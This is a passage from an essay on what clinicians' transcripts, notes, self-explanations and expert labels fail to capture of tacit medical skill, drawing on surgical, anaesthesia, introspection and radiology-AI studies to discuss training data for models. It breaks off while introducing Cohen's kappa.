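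Professional bodies still ask for checks that patients understand. Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists (RCoA) includes one in its advice on how anaesthesia associates, who work under a doctor's supervision, should explain their role to patients. For this habit, such advice is better training data than transcripts like Braddock's, which contain very few checks. A model trained on the advice could learn to check understanding more often than doctors do.

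### Surgeons who slow down

Much of an experienced surgeon's work is automatic, and safety depends partly on knowing when to stop working automatically. Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied this change in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*. They interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties at four teaching hospitals. They also watched five surgeons who operate on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts through 29 operations, a total of 147 hours.

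The most obvious form of slowing down is to stop operating. According to Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, which describes the study, some surgeons stopped when they were uncertain to look at the patient's images or ask a colleague for help, and spoke of needing to "regroup". Others carried on but became irritated by noise they had been ignoring, and told people to remove the distraction. A surgeon might also let the chatter continue and concentrate harder. In the slightest form, which Moulton and colleagues call fine-tuning, the surgeon deals with a minor event while the operation proceeds as before.

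People nearby can often tell that something has changed, though it takes experience. "Good nurses get it and residents may not", one surgeon said of the moments when the room should go quiet. Mort and colleagues describe a similar "hush" in English anaesthetic rooms as the patient loses consciousness. In one case they observed, a nurse came in looking for another doctor just after the patient had gone to sleep. The anaesthetist answered her, lost his place and had to ask himself what he had been doing.

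Surgeons sometimes fail to slow down when they should. Moulton and colleagues call this drifting, and it led to errors and near misses. A surgeon who is fine-tuning also keeps operating at the usual pace but is paying attention, so the two may look much the same to an observer. Moulton and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to think of automatic behaviour as effortless, because people can do it attentively or inattentively.

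That conclusion bears on a dispute in philosophy. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of AI, held that skilled coping involves no concepts and does not express a mind. Thornton (2010), in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, objects that this would split a clinician's judgement into mindless skill and thoughtful knowledge, and leave unclear how either could inform the other. Moulton's surgeons seem to fit Thornton's view better. When a surgeon working by routine slows down because a tumour is stuck to the surrounding tissue, the surgeon must have grasped what that means for the operation.

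Surgeons in the interviews named an adherent tumour as one of the triggers. A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), separates such surprises from moments that a surgeon plans for. The planned moments include steps that are dangerous in every patient, such as tying the superior thyroid vessels in the neck, and abnormalities on a scan that will need care. The surgeons also said that fatigue and confidence affect whether they slow down.

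Hospitals can write rules for moments they can plan for. HQSC's *Surgical safety checklist and briefings*, from New Zealand's health quality agency, has the team discuss potential difficulties and contingency plans, and sets checks at fixed points, such as before the anaesthetic. A tutorial from the WFSA, the world federation of anaesthetists' societies, quotes an American statement that staff should limit distractions and, when possible, eliminate them. But a team could complete the checklist and the surgeon could still carry on past the adherent tumour without pausing an hour later, because nobody knew it would be there.

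Moulton and colleagues set out to describe slowing down, and did not test whether surgeons who do it more have fewer complications. The idea of drifting also depends somewhat on hindsight. A lapse of attention that ends in a near miss is easy to remember and report, while one that does no harm may go unnoticed, even by the surgeon.

### When the monitor looks wrong

Anaesthetists start with a plan for each patient but often have to change it. Mort, Goodwin and colleagues observed this work for more than 140 hours in two English hospitals. Their team included a consultant anaesthetist and a former anaesthetic nurse. They also did 21 interviews, and in four of these they went through a session's notes with someone who had been there.

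During one operation, the monitor showed that a man on dialysis was breathing in carbon dioxide, which should not happen. The anaesthetist's assistant wondered about malignant hyperthermia, a rare inherited reaction to anaesthetics in which carbon dioxide and body temperature both rise. The anaesthetist doubted it, because the man had already had so many anaesthetics. They checked the connections and felt around the canister that absorbs carbon dioxide, but found no leak. The anaesthetist decided the reading was wrong and carried on, occasionally looking at the monitor or feeling the man's forehead with the back of a hand. Forty-five minutes later, the man's temperature had slowly fallen to 36.3°C, and the assistant wrapped his head to keep him warm. Nobody ever found out what had caused the reading, but the anaesthetist said afterwards that the fall in temperature had been "comforting",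 since it counted against malignant hyperthermia.

This would be hard to turn into a rule about carbon dioxide. *Acting in anaesthesia* (Goodwin, 2005), a thesis from the same fieldwork, points out that an abnormal reading may mean that the patient needs more ventilation, is developing septicaemia or has malignant hyperthermia. The right response depends on which it is, and here the deciding evidence was the man's history and the warmth of his skin.

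Other anaesthetists responded differently to surprising readings. When a monitor showed an implausibly high heart rate, an assistant reached under the drapes and replaced the sensors, and the monitor then showed 83. One anaesthetist saw a very low blood pressure but could still feel a good pulse, so he did not believe the reading and waited for the next one, which was 103. When an alarm signalled that a patient was not breathing, another anaesthetist gave breaths by hand, looked at the pupils and tested the nerves with a stimulator. Another silenced an alarm for a slow heartbeat and went on talking to a colleague.

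The last of these may not have been careless, though it looks that way. The alarm limits suit an average patient and don't account for whether this one takes beta blockers, which slow the heart. Anaesthetists can reset the limits for each patient, but they often choose not to because they might forget to change them back for the next one. However, Mort and colleagues did not try to judge whether each decision was correct, and an anaesthetist who silenced alarms out of habit would have looked the same in their notes.

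They also recorded a case in which the anaesthetist, a trainee, did not change course. He had just reached the ward to assess a patient when a nurse called to say that theatre was ready, so he had to hurry. The patient was clammy, had recently had a fever and had a heart rate of 150. During the operation the trainee gave him large amounts of fluid and thought about testing his blood gases, but did not. At the end the patient turned blue, the trainee had to put the breathing tube back, and a colleague took over. The patient had been septic for hours, and the trainee later said that "it was all there" but that he "didn't put it together".

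A simple written rule to test the blood gases of any clammy patient with a racing heart might have helped the trainee, who had the facts but lacked the experience to connect them. That should trouble anaesthetists who dislike protocols. Thornton quotes a consultant from the same research project who complained about theatre nurses coming back from a life-support course and telling the consultant which drugs to use. The consultant feared that doctors would lose the ability to treat each patient as an individual. Thornton also describes an anaesthetist who had to choose between two conflicting guidelines, and a senior anaesthetist who, rightly or wrongly, set aside the standard advice a student had offered. Experienced people probably do need the freedom to make such decisions.

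Even good adjustments tend to go unmentioned afterwards. At the end of a complicated examination of a patient's airways, one anaesthetist had no hand free, so he used his foot to squeeze the bag that pushes air into the lungs. He showed a colleague how to do it and let her try. Mort and colleagues remark that no textbook describes this technique. A few minutes later, the anaesthetist handed the patient over to a recovery nurse and called the anaesthetic "standard".

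### Care as repeated adjustment

The Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol sees care as mostly adjustment. In *The Logic of Care* (2008), which draws on fieldwork among people with diabetes and those who treat them, she contrasts this kind of care with a "logic of choice". Under the logic of choice, the professional supplies facts, the patient decides what matters, and the treatment follows from the decision. Mol thinks life with a long illness is seldom so orderly. A nurse and a patient may agree on a blood sugar target, then find that it causes dangerous lows on days when the patient cycles to work. They could then change the dose, the meals, the cycling or the target itself. They couldn't have known the right target at the start because they discover it by trying.

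Braddock and colleagues' method belongs to the logic of choice. Their coders counted a decision only when somebody committed to a definite course of action, and they examined one visit per patient. A doctor who says "try these and come back in a month" may be planning to check everything at the next visit, which the coders would not see. Braddock and colleagues accept that doctors and patients who know each other well may leave things unsaid, but insist that some minimum must be said at each visit. They have a point, because the bus driver might not have come back. Mol's account is partly an argument about what good care should be, and it offers little help in distinguishing careful adjustment over time from a series of poor guesses.

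### Timing

Checking in, hesitating and changing course are responses to something that has just happened, so counting how often a doctor does them can be misleading. A surgeon who stopped at every step would score highly for caution, but would also keep patients under anaesthetic for longer, and the nurses would soon stop paying attention to the pauses. Judging a pause requires knowing what came before it. It would also be useful to know when the surgeon saw something slightly odd and was right to continue.

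Some cues are easy to put into a rule. One is "when the patient has finished describing the first problem". After a five-minute training video, the GPs in Leydon's study asked their question as instructed in 87% of the consultations checked. The thyroid vessels are another easy cue, because they are in roughly the same place in every neck. For cues like these, a written instruction may capture most of what an experienced colleague would do, but no list could cover everything that ought to make a surgeon stop.

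A few seconds can matter when removing a breathing tube. Mort and colleagues watched an anaesthetist wake a woman after an operation while a medical student stood by. The anaesthetist explained that the tube could come out once she was happy that the patient was breathing regularly, but "not quite yet". The patient moved, and her carbon dioxide trace began to rise and fall, as it does with each breath. Then she lay still and the trace went flat. She gagged, chewed on the tube and rubbed her eye. When the trace picked up again, the anaesthetist squeezed the bag once more and pulled the tube out. The trainee with the septic patient had removed the tube after the man "just moved his arm a bit". Sepsis may have caused much of what followed, so the timing may not have been to blame. But an ordinary anaesthetic record could describe both actions as "tube removed".

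## What experts leave out when they explain or record their work

If the medical student had asked the anaesthetist afterwards how she had known when to pull the tube out, the anaesthetist would probably have repeated that the patient had to be breathing regularly. That does not explain why she waited when the trace first began to rise and fall. Asking experts is still the simplest way to find out what they do, and developers pay them to write explanations for models to learn from. How much experts include in these explanations depends partly on how memory works and partly on what they are asked.

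### Why practice makes a skill harder to describe

Most adults who multiply 17 by 45 in their heads can say afterwards that they got 315 on the way to 765, but when they add 3 and 4, they can report only the answer. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) uses problems like these to explain which parts of their thinking people can describe.

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at a time. They can also report some earlier thoughts, if those were stored in long-term memory and can be retrieved. When a beginner works through a task, the result of each step passes through short-term memory. With enough practice the steps become automatic, and only the final result reaches short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes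 it run about ten times as fast but makes the intermediate results unavailable.

A trainee may be able to describe a step that her teacher cannot, because the teacher performs it every day and no longer attends to it. Even beginners cannot describe how they do some things, such as recognising a face, one of Polanyi's examples.

### Sincere answers that are wrong

People who cannot observe how they reached a judgement seldom say so. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such people instead give a plausible reason and believe it. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that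 it had mattered, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

Nisbett and Wilson think the shoppers asked themselves what makes people like stockings, and came up with the knit or the weave. To test this idea in a further experiment, researchers had women read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how much each detail would influence someone's judgment.

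For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects very closely, with a correlation of 0.94, but the guesses matched them just as well (0.98). For judgements of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' correlations ranged from -0.31 to 0.14, and the guessers did about as badly. So even when people report their reasons correctly, they may only be reporting what anyone would have guessed. (Other psychologists later reanalysed this experiment and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning.)

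Professionals explained their judgements somewhat more accurately than shoppers did. When several researchers asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave each test score or financial figure, the answers at least partly matched the weights implied by their actual judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these professionals were reciting rules from their training and could have given the same answers before judging any cases. If so, when a developer pays experts to explain their decisions, much of what they write may be textbook rules.

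Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that people would tend to leave out posture, gaze and tone of voice when explaining what they think of someone, because we have few words for these things. They predicted that people would also tend to miss the influence of things that did not happen. The bus driver's pause before "fine" fits both descriptions, and his doctor might sincerely have told a researcher that she always asks patients how they feel about a new drug.

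This evidence is limited because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and most of their subjects were students or shoppers with no special skill at the task. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of the stocking experiment, also argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

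More recent experiments have also found people better at explaining their own choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent. It then compared each person's account of how they decided with the process inferred from their choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but it was often high. People were more accurate than outside observers, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Weighing up several features of a flat is probably slower and more deliberate than noticing that a patient is reluctant, though, so professionals may be much better at explaining some of their decisions than others.

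### Which reports to believe

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the results that Nisbett and Wilson had collected, but blamed the questions for the subjects' inaccurate answers. A shopper cannot remember that an item's position influenced her choice, because the influence shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. Other subjects had to say how they would have reacted to a story with a passage missing, or why they had tolerated more electric shock than average. The subjects never had this information in short-term memory, so they could only guess.

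A better method is to have people say what they are thinking while they work. If that isn't possible, an interviewer can ask them right afterwards what they remember of that occasion, and leave the theorising to the researchers. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule as they went along, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

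Asking experts for reasons is riskier, because it can change their judgement. When a researcher had clinical psychologists explain their assessments as they made them, the psychologists took two or three times as long and seem to have weighed the evidence differently than before. Ericsson and Simon suggest that explaining replaced quick recognition with slower reasoning. A doctor who writes out step-by-step reasoning for a model to imitate may likewise record a way of thinking she does not use with patients.

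When professionals think aloud, they can reveal differences in reasoning that a record of their decisions would hide. In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) asked 20 Swedish GPs to think aloud about six written cases, revealed a little at a time. Learning that a patient smoked made some GPs more inclined to prescribe a drug and others less. Perhaps some saw a higher risk of heart disease, while others wanted to deal with the smoking first.

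But these GPs were reading cases on their own. A doctor can hardly say aloud that a patient looks unconvinced while the patient is sitting there. Such reports are also incomplete, and Ericsson and Simon quote an earlier psychologist's warning that such a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". The two camps agree that experts cannot simply report the most practised parts of a skill, whatever the interviewer asks.

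### Interviewing experts properly

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering some of the steps experts leave out. Researchers at the University of Southern California have used it to study how surgeons teach.

The analyst first recruits several experts, because each will forget different things. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Each surgeon then described the procedure from memory and tried to add anything missing. The analyst began to probe only after this, going through the film with the surgeon and asking about the decisions behind each action.

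In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) describe the questions in more detail. The interviewer asks about the goal of the procedure, the equipment, the main steps, and when a surgeon should or should not perform it. For every decision, the interviewer asks what the alternatives are and what would make the surgeon choose each one. The analyst writes up each interview and sends it back for correction, then merges the accounts into one document, which all the experts review again. The last step is to pick out the critical decisions and combine them with the actions in a checklist.

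This kind of analysis is slow, and Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours. It also identifies some decisions without fully capturing how experts make them. For example, the colonoscopy list includes "Determine how much you can push without causing harm". A trainee needs to know to make this decision, but would still have to learn from practice how much resistance is too much.

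### What the surgeons left out

The best-known figures come from *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck so that a patient with a blocked airway can breathe. The researchers filmed and transcribed the lessons and compared them with a "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

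On average, an expert left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%). The experts explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Their lessons covered about 40% of all the steps on average. In interviews designed to find what was missing, they described 44% before any prompting and 66% after it.

Three teachers of one procedure at one university are a tiny sample. The earlier colonoscopy study found similar figures, but it also had only three surgeons. Those surgeons were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to be as thorough as possible. They mentioned 46% to 61% of the essential steps, explained how to do 26% to 50% of them, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

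A bigger difficulty is that the researchers made the gold standard by interviewing surgeons, so "71% omitted" means 71% of the steps that a group of surgeons mentioned when prompted. If every surgeon left out a step, the list would lack it too, and the true omission rate would be higher than reported. The reported rate could also be too high, because a merged list may include one surgeon's personal habits, and a colleague who works differently would appear to have forgotten them.

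The researchers also worked from transcripts, which would miss a step that a surgeon taught silently, such as steadying the windpipe with one hand while a student watched. The figures may therefore exaggerate how badly surgeons teach. They better reflect how much is missing from the text of a lesson, which is all that a language model trained on transcripts would receive.

### Whether the fuller account helped learners

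If the interviews recovered something useful, students who learned from them should perform better. Campbell and colleagues tested this with 26 medical students and surgical trainees learning cricothyrotomy. They randomly assigned 12 to lessons based on interviews with six trauma surgeons and 14 to the usual lessons. Both groups had a lecture and guided practice. Five surgeons then watched each learner perform the procedure on a model, without knowing which group the learner was in.

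The first group scored an average of 17.75 out of 19 and the second 15.14, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the steps and decisions. This is roughly what one would expect if the lessons already covered what to do and the interviews added how to do it.

Some of the first group's advantage, however, may have come from knowing what the examiners would look for. The examiners' checklist came from the same interviews as the group's lessons, the group had practised with a printed aid based on that checklist, and their instructor was one of the surgeons interviewed. The paper's breakdown of the learners' confidence ratings also gives group sizes of 10 and 21, which do not match the trial's 12 and 14. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the first group would do better with a patient who could not breathe.

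### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Computer scientists had met the same problem decades earlier, when they built expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules obtained from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the program on some cases. The specialist then looked at the program's mistakes and often thought of something he had left out. This process could take years, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field at Stanford, called it a critical bottleneck. By the 1980s, "the knowledge acquisition bottleneck" was a standard complaint.

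Rules drawn from interviews with experts could still work well. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, slightly more than they accepted from the best of five Stanford faculty members.

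The gaps became clearer when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule about alcoholics with meningitis applied only to patients over 17. The age limit was meant to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the rule did not include that reason. Clancey concluded in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that the rules lacked both the medical reasons behind them and the strategy a doctor uses to decide what to consider first. The program could often reach the right answer without either, but a student could not learn to be a doctor from its rules.

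Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who began observing expert-system laboratories in 1986, thought the engineers had partly created the bottleneck themselves. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she describes how they spoke of "extracting" knowledge, as if it lay ready-made in the expert's head. They had little training in interviewing, often relied on a single expert, and seldom watched that expert at work. When the expert's answers were incomplete or inconsistent, they tended to blame the expert.

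The engineers also gave incomplete accounts of their own work. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports that they described it as solving problems and writing programs. She saw them spend much of their time in meetings, answering messages and keeping the laboratory running, but they did not count this as real work. Engineers who did not count their own meetings as work were unlikely to ask a doctor about conversations with colleagues, where Gabbay and le May later found mindlines forming.

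### Good reasons for bad records

Interviews are expensive, but hospitals already hold enormous numbers of notes that experts wrote during or soon after the work. These notes should be less affected by faded memory, but experts wrote them for purposes other than teaching a stranger how to practise.

In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to use the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles to find out how it selected patients for treatment, but many of the files lacked even basic information. In "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he and Egon Bittner argued that staff had practical reasons for leaving information out, and that carelessness was not the main cause. Filling in forms took time from patients, and staff could not know which details somebody might want years later. They also knew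 that somebody might use the files to check up on them.

Garfinkel and Bittner thought the clinic's files made more sense as something like the papers behind a contract, used mainly to show, if anyone asked, that the clinic had dealt properly with the patient. The expected readers were colleagues who already knew how the clinic worked and could fill in what the files left out. Garfinkel's own research assistants also used what they already knew about the clinic to interpret ambiguous files, although the files were supposed to be their evidence of how it worked. A language model trained on such files would have to guess that knowledge or do without it.

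Marc Berg, a Dutch sociologist who studied hospital wards, saw the medical record as one of the tools of the work and objected to treating it as a poor copy of that work. *Practices of reading and writing* (1996) describes how doctors reduce a patient's long story to a few items that point towards a next step. In his view, leaving out most of the conversation makes the note useful, because a colleague can act on it without hearing the story again.

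Berg and Els Goorman later argued in *The contextual nature of medical information* (1999) that the further medical information has to travel from where it was recorded, the more work it takes to make it usable. "Diuretic impractical" is enough for a partner in the same practice who knows the patient. But someone would have to add the bus route, and perhaps the pause, before a model could learn anything about prescribing from the note.

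### What notes omit from the conversation

Researchers can measure some of what clinical notes leave out by comparing them with recordings of the visits. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared transcripts of 49 filmed visits at American veterans' clinics with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote afterwards.

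Notes included 92% of the psychosocial issues that clinicians raised, such as trouble getting enough food, but only 45% of those that patients raised. For medical problems raised by patients, the figure was 31%. Weiner and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including that clinicians forgot, did not recognise the problem or thought they had already dealt with it. Whatever the reason, the notes make it look as if clinicians set the agenda more than they did. A model trained on them would have few examples to learn from in which a patient changes the subject and the doctor follows.

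Nearly half of the notes also included information or observations that the reviewers could not find in the transcript. Some of this may be accurate, because a clinician can examine a patient without speaking. But electronic record systems offer templates that insert ready-made text, including normal examination findings, and a busy clinician may not check every line. Weiner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits. The notes from those visits left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones.

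Despite all this, the veterans' notes looked good. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers gave them an average of 4.6 for internal consistency and 4.5 for being easy to understand, but only 3.7 for thoroughness. Someone selecting notes as training data could easily judge consistency and clarity from the notes alone, but would need a recording of the visit to judge thoroughness.

AI scribes draft the note from a recording, so they do not depend on a tired doctor's memory, but early results were mixed. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024) tested GPT-4 on transcripts of 14 visits staged with trained actors. Two clinical experts had listed the key elements each note should contain. GPT-4 averaged about 24 errors per case, and 86% of these were omissions. Current models are much stronger and probably miss far fewer of the listed elements.

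However, a better model would not change what the experts put on the list. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) defines a comprehensive note as one with all relevant information, such as the patient's history, examination findings, test results and treatment plan. A note could get full marks without mentioning that the doctor had first proposed something else.

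An AI scribe that works from sound also misses whatever nobody says aloud. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* (2026), researchers used a phone to record 68 orthopaedic visits, and a member of staff had to add each patient's age and sex before the AI processed the recording. Video would preserve more. Most of the five physicians who tried *PhenoPad*, a note-taking system with a microphone and camera, thought recordings would complement notes well, partly because they can capture patients' emotions and facial expressions.

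In the bus driver's case, even a scribe that works only from audio would probably write a better note than the doctor did, because it might well explain why she chose another drug. But it would probably record his reason as something he simply mentioned, and leave out that he had first said "fine".

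## What expert labels leave out

A better scribe would give developers a fuller account of what happened in the room, but to teach a model what should have happened, they often pay experts to judge the case afterwards. The experts' answer becomes the case's ground-truth label, which developers treat as correct in training and testing. Labelling seems to avoid the bottleneck that held up expert systems, because the expert only has to give the right answer and the model learns how to get from the case to that answer.

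Suppose a developer turns the bus driver's visit into a case of this kind. Five doctors receive a paragraph containing his age, his medical history and three blood pressure readings, and choose between "treat now" and "wait and ask". Three choose to treat. The other two would wait, perhaps because the paragraph contains nothing about how he lives. A program counts the votes and stores one label, "treat now", with no record of the two doctors' doubts. The driver's pause is also missing, because the paragraph never mentioned it.

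### Five tools with excellent scores

Radiologists at a large American hospital learned how much labels can leave out while choosing AI tools for their department. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed 23 managers there, all doctors who helped assess AI, from January to November 2019. The researchers observed 31 meetings and carried out 22 interviews.

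The department tested five tools that analyse scans. The developers reported high scores, mostly as an AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a tool that always ranks diseased cases above healthy ones scores 1. (The brain tumour scores come from a similar measure that suits outlines better.)

| Tool | Reported score | Where the developers' labels came from | Outcome at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
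| Bone age, from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Went forward |
| Brain tumour outlines, from MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Went forward |
| Mammography | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Unclear |
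| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Laboratory results, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Unclear |

The hospital then ran its own pilots. For each tool, the managers chose local experts to label a set of cases and checked how well the tool's answers matched theirs. All five tools did worse than expected. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious". They included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

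The managers examined their own labels for an explanation and were soon arguing about those too. They projected one expert's outline of a brain tumour on a screen and described very different ways they would have drawn it. Radiologists judge bone age by comparing the X-ray with pictures in an atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. One manager admitted having no idea how good the experts were.

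Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the developers had captured the radiologists' answers, or know-what, but not the know-how they use to cope with uncertainty. That is plausible, but the pilots alone are not enough to establish it. Some of the tools may simply have worked less well on the hospital's images, which were messier than the research images. The paper gives no scores for the pilots, and the hospital mostly compared the tools with one or two of its own radiologists, so a poor result could also mean that the hospital's label was wrong. Current models are far more capable than these narrow image classifiers from 2019, but a more capable model would not have settled the managers' argument about where the tumour ended.

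Even so, the department took three of the tools further. The chest tool only moved urgent X-rays up the queue. Radiologists would still read every X-ray as usual, so a false alarm would do little harm. The managers had so little confidence in existing methods for assessing brain tumours and bone age that they thought even a flawed tool might be an improvement. They also hoped to save time, although the pilots had not measured it. They were warier of the two breast tools, because they could not tell which was right when a tool and a radiologist disagreed about a possible cancer. The ultrasound tool could also slow radiologists down, since they had to draw boxes around each lesion before it could begin. A tool built on doubtful labels can evidently still be useful if the people using it keep doing the work that the labels left out.

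### What the labeller sees

A radiologist reading a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier ones, because a shadow that has looked the same for six years is less worrying than a new one. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, the profession considers it malpractice to skip this comparison. But the managers discovered that the experts labelling ground-truth cases for the mammography tool had looked only at the current image, which one manager said was "not even close to real practice". The developers had deliberately set it up this way to make an "apples-to-apples" comparison between the experts and the tool, which analysed a single mammogram.

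The developers had a reasonable motive for withholding the earlier images. If the radiologists had seen more than the tool did, nobody could have told whether they did better because of skill or extra information. But this meant the radiologists were tested without information they need to work properly. The paper lists biopsy results as the tool's ground truth, so the restriction may have affected the radiologists' scores more than the tool's training. The tool reportedly beat the radiologists by 0.11 in AUC, and part of that lead may have come from the restriction.

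A biopsy result is better evidence of cancer than anyone's opinion of a scan, but it doesn't show how a radiologist decided that the patient needed a biopsy. Radiologists judge one another partly on such decisions. A radiologist sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend herself by showing that she followed accepted practice.

Experts who label written cases can't look at a scan or question the patient. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) asked 13 oncologists to label the notes of 121 patients with lung cancer. Each patient's notes averaged about 55,000 characters, and the oncologists, who cost $500 an hour, spent an average of 46.5 minutes on them.

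Unell and colleagues wanted to test whether models could apply a national cancer guideline. They decided against using the treatments patients had received as labels, because real decisions also reflect patients' preferences, drug availability, hospital protocols and the doctor's experience. This makes sense for a test of guideline knowledge. But a developer who made the same choice when teaching a model how oncologists treat patients would exclude much of their unwritten practice before labelling began.

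### What the instructions allow

The instructions narrowed the task further. The oncologists had to trace each patient's route through the guideline's decision tree, searching the notes for key terms if they wished, and tick a box if the care complied. They had to give a brief reason if they thought it did not comply, but otherwise gave only the route. The bus driver's second-choice drug was on his guideline's list, so under instructions like these his treatment would count as compliant and nobody would explain it.

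People who manage labelling often treat any departure from the instructions as a mistake. The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) define annotation errors as labels that do not fit the stated guidelines. They separate errors from ambiguous cases, where vague instructions allow several correct answers, and from subjective ones, where the answer depends on personal values or tastes. This definition of error is practical, but it gives odd results when the task is badly designed. If the instructions left out the earlier mammograms, a radiologist who insisted on looking them up would be making an annotation error, even though their profession calls skipping them malpractice.

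Labelling teams also change the instructions they are given. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) covers systems that interpret data from cameras and other sensors. One expert in the paper said clients often provide guidelines but "we frequently revise them to improve efficiency". Others described instructions that were incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. Annotators often did not know what the labels were for, and said they could do better if they did.

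The right label can depend on what it will be used for. Before testing the chest tool, the hospital's managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many X-rays the tool would move up the queue. A labeller who thought she was helping to build a diagnostic tool would have been right to call the same heart abnormal.

It is hard to say how often annotators depart from their instructions, because outsiders can rarely check. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers on language processing published between 2018 and 2025. The papers made the guidelines available for only 34.1% of the tasks and mentioned training the annotators for 18.7%. (Some researchers may have trained their annotators without mentioning it.)

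Published guidelines have gaps too. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026), a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, cites an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation. Of the guidelines examined, 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as ambiguous definitions or awkward cases the writers had not considered. An annotator who meets such a case has to improvise, and unless the form has a comment box, the label will look like any other.

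### Two hundred missing judgements

Suppose the developer collects 100 cases like the bus driver's, and in each one the five doctors split three to two in favour of treating. That gives 300 judgements for treating and 200 for waiting. After a majority vote, all 100 labels are "treat now", and the 200 judgements for waiting are gone. A model trained on these labels would have no examples of waiting to learn from. If the developer tested it on cases labelled the same way, it could score 100% without ever asking a patient anything.

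The 100 labels are also the same whether the same two doctors wanted to wait every time or a different pair did. If it was the same two, they probably apply a different standard from the other three, and it would be worth finding out why. If the pair changed, the cases themselves are probably borderline.

Averages also hide disagreement. In the bone age pilot, the hospital used the average of two radiologists' estimates as the correct answer. If one had estimated a child's bone age at eight years and the other at ten, the label would have been nine, which neither had given.

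Merging labels can also remove judgements about timing. For *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three senior clinicians read 207 practice consultations between medical students and a simulated patient. They decided whether a tutor should step in after each of the students' 2,350 messages, and the majority's answer became the label. If only one of the three would have stepped in, the student was labelled as needing no help. The clinicians agreed much more about what a student was doing, such as taking a history or offering reassurance, than about when a tutor should intervene.

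### How researchers measure agreement

Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for chance. Suppose two doctors each choose "treat" in 60 of 100 cases and "wait" in the other 40. If they chose at random at these rates, they would both choose "treat" in about 36 cases (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and "wait" in about 16 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). They would agree on 52 cases without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far their actual agreement exceeds this:

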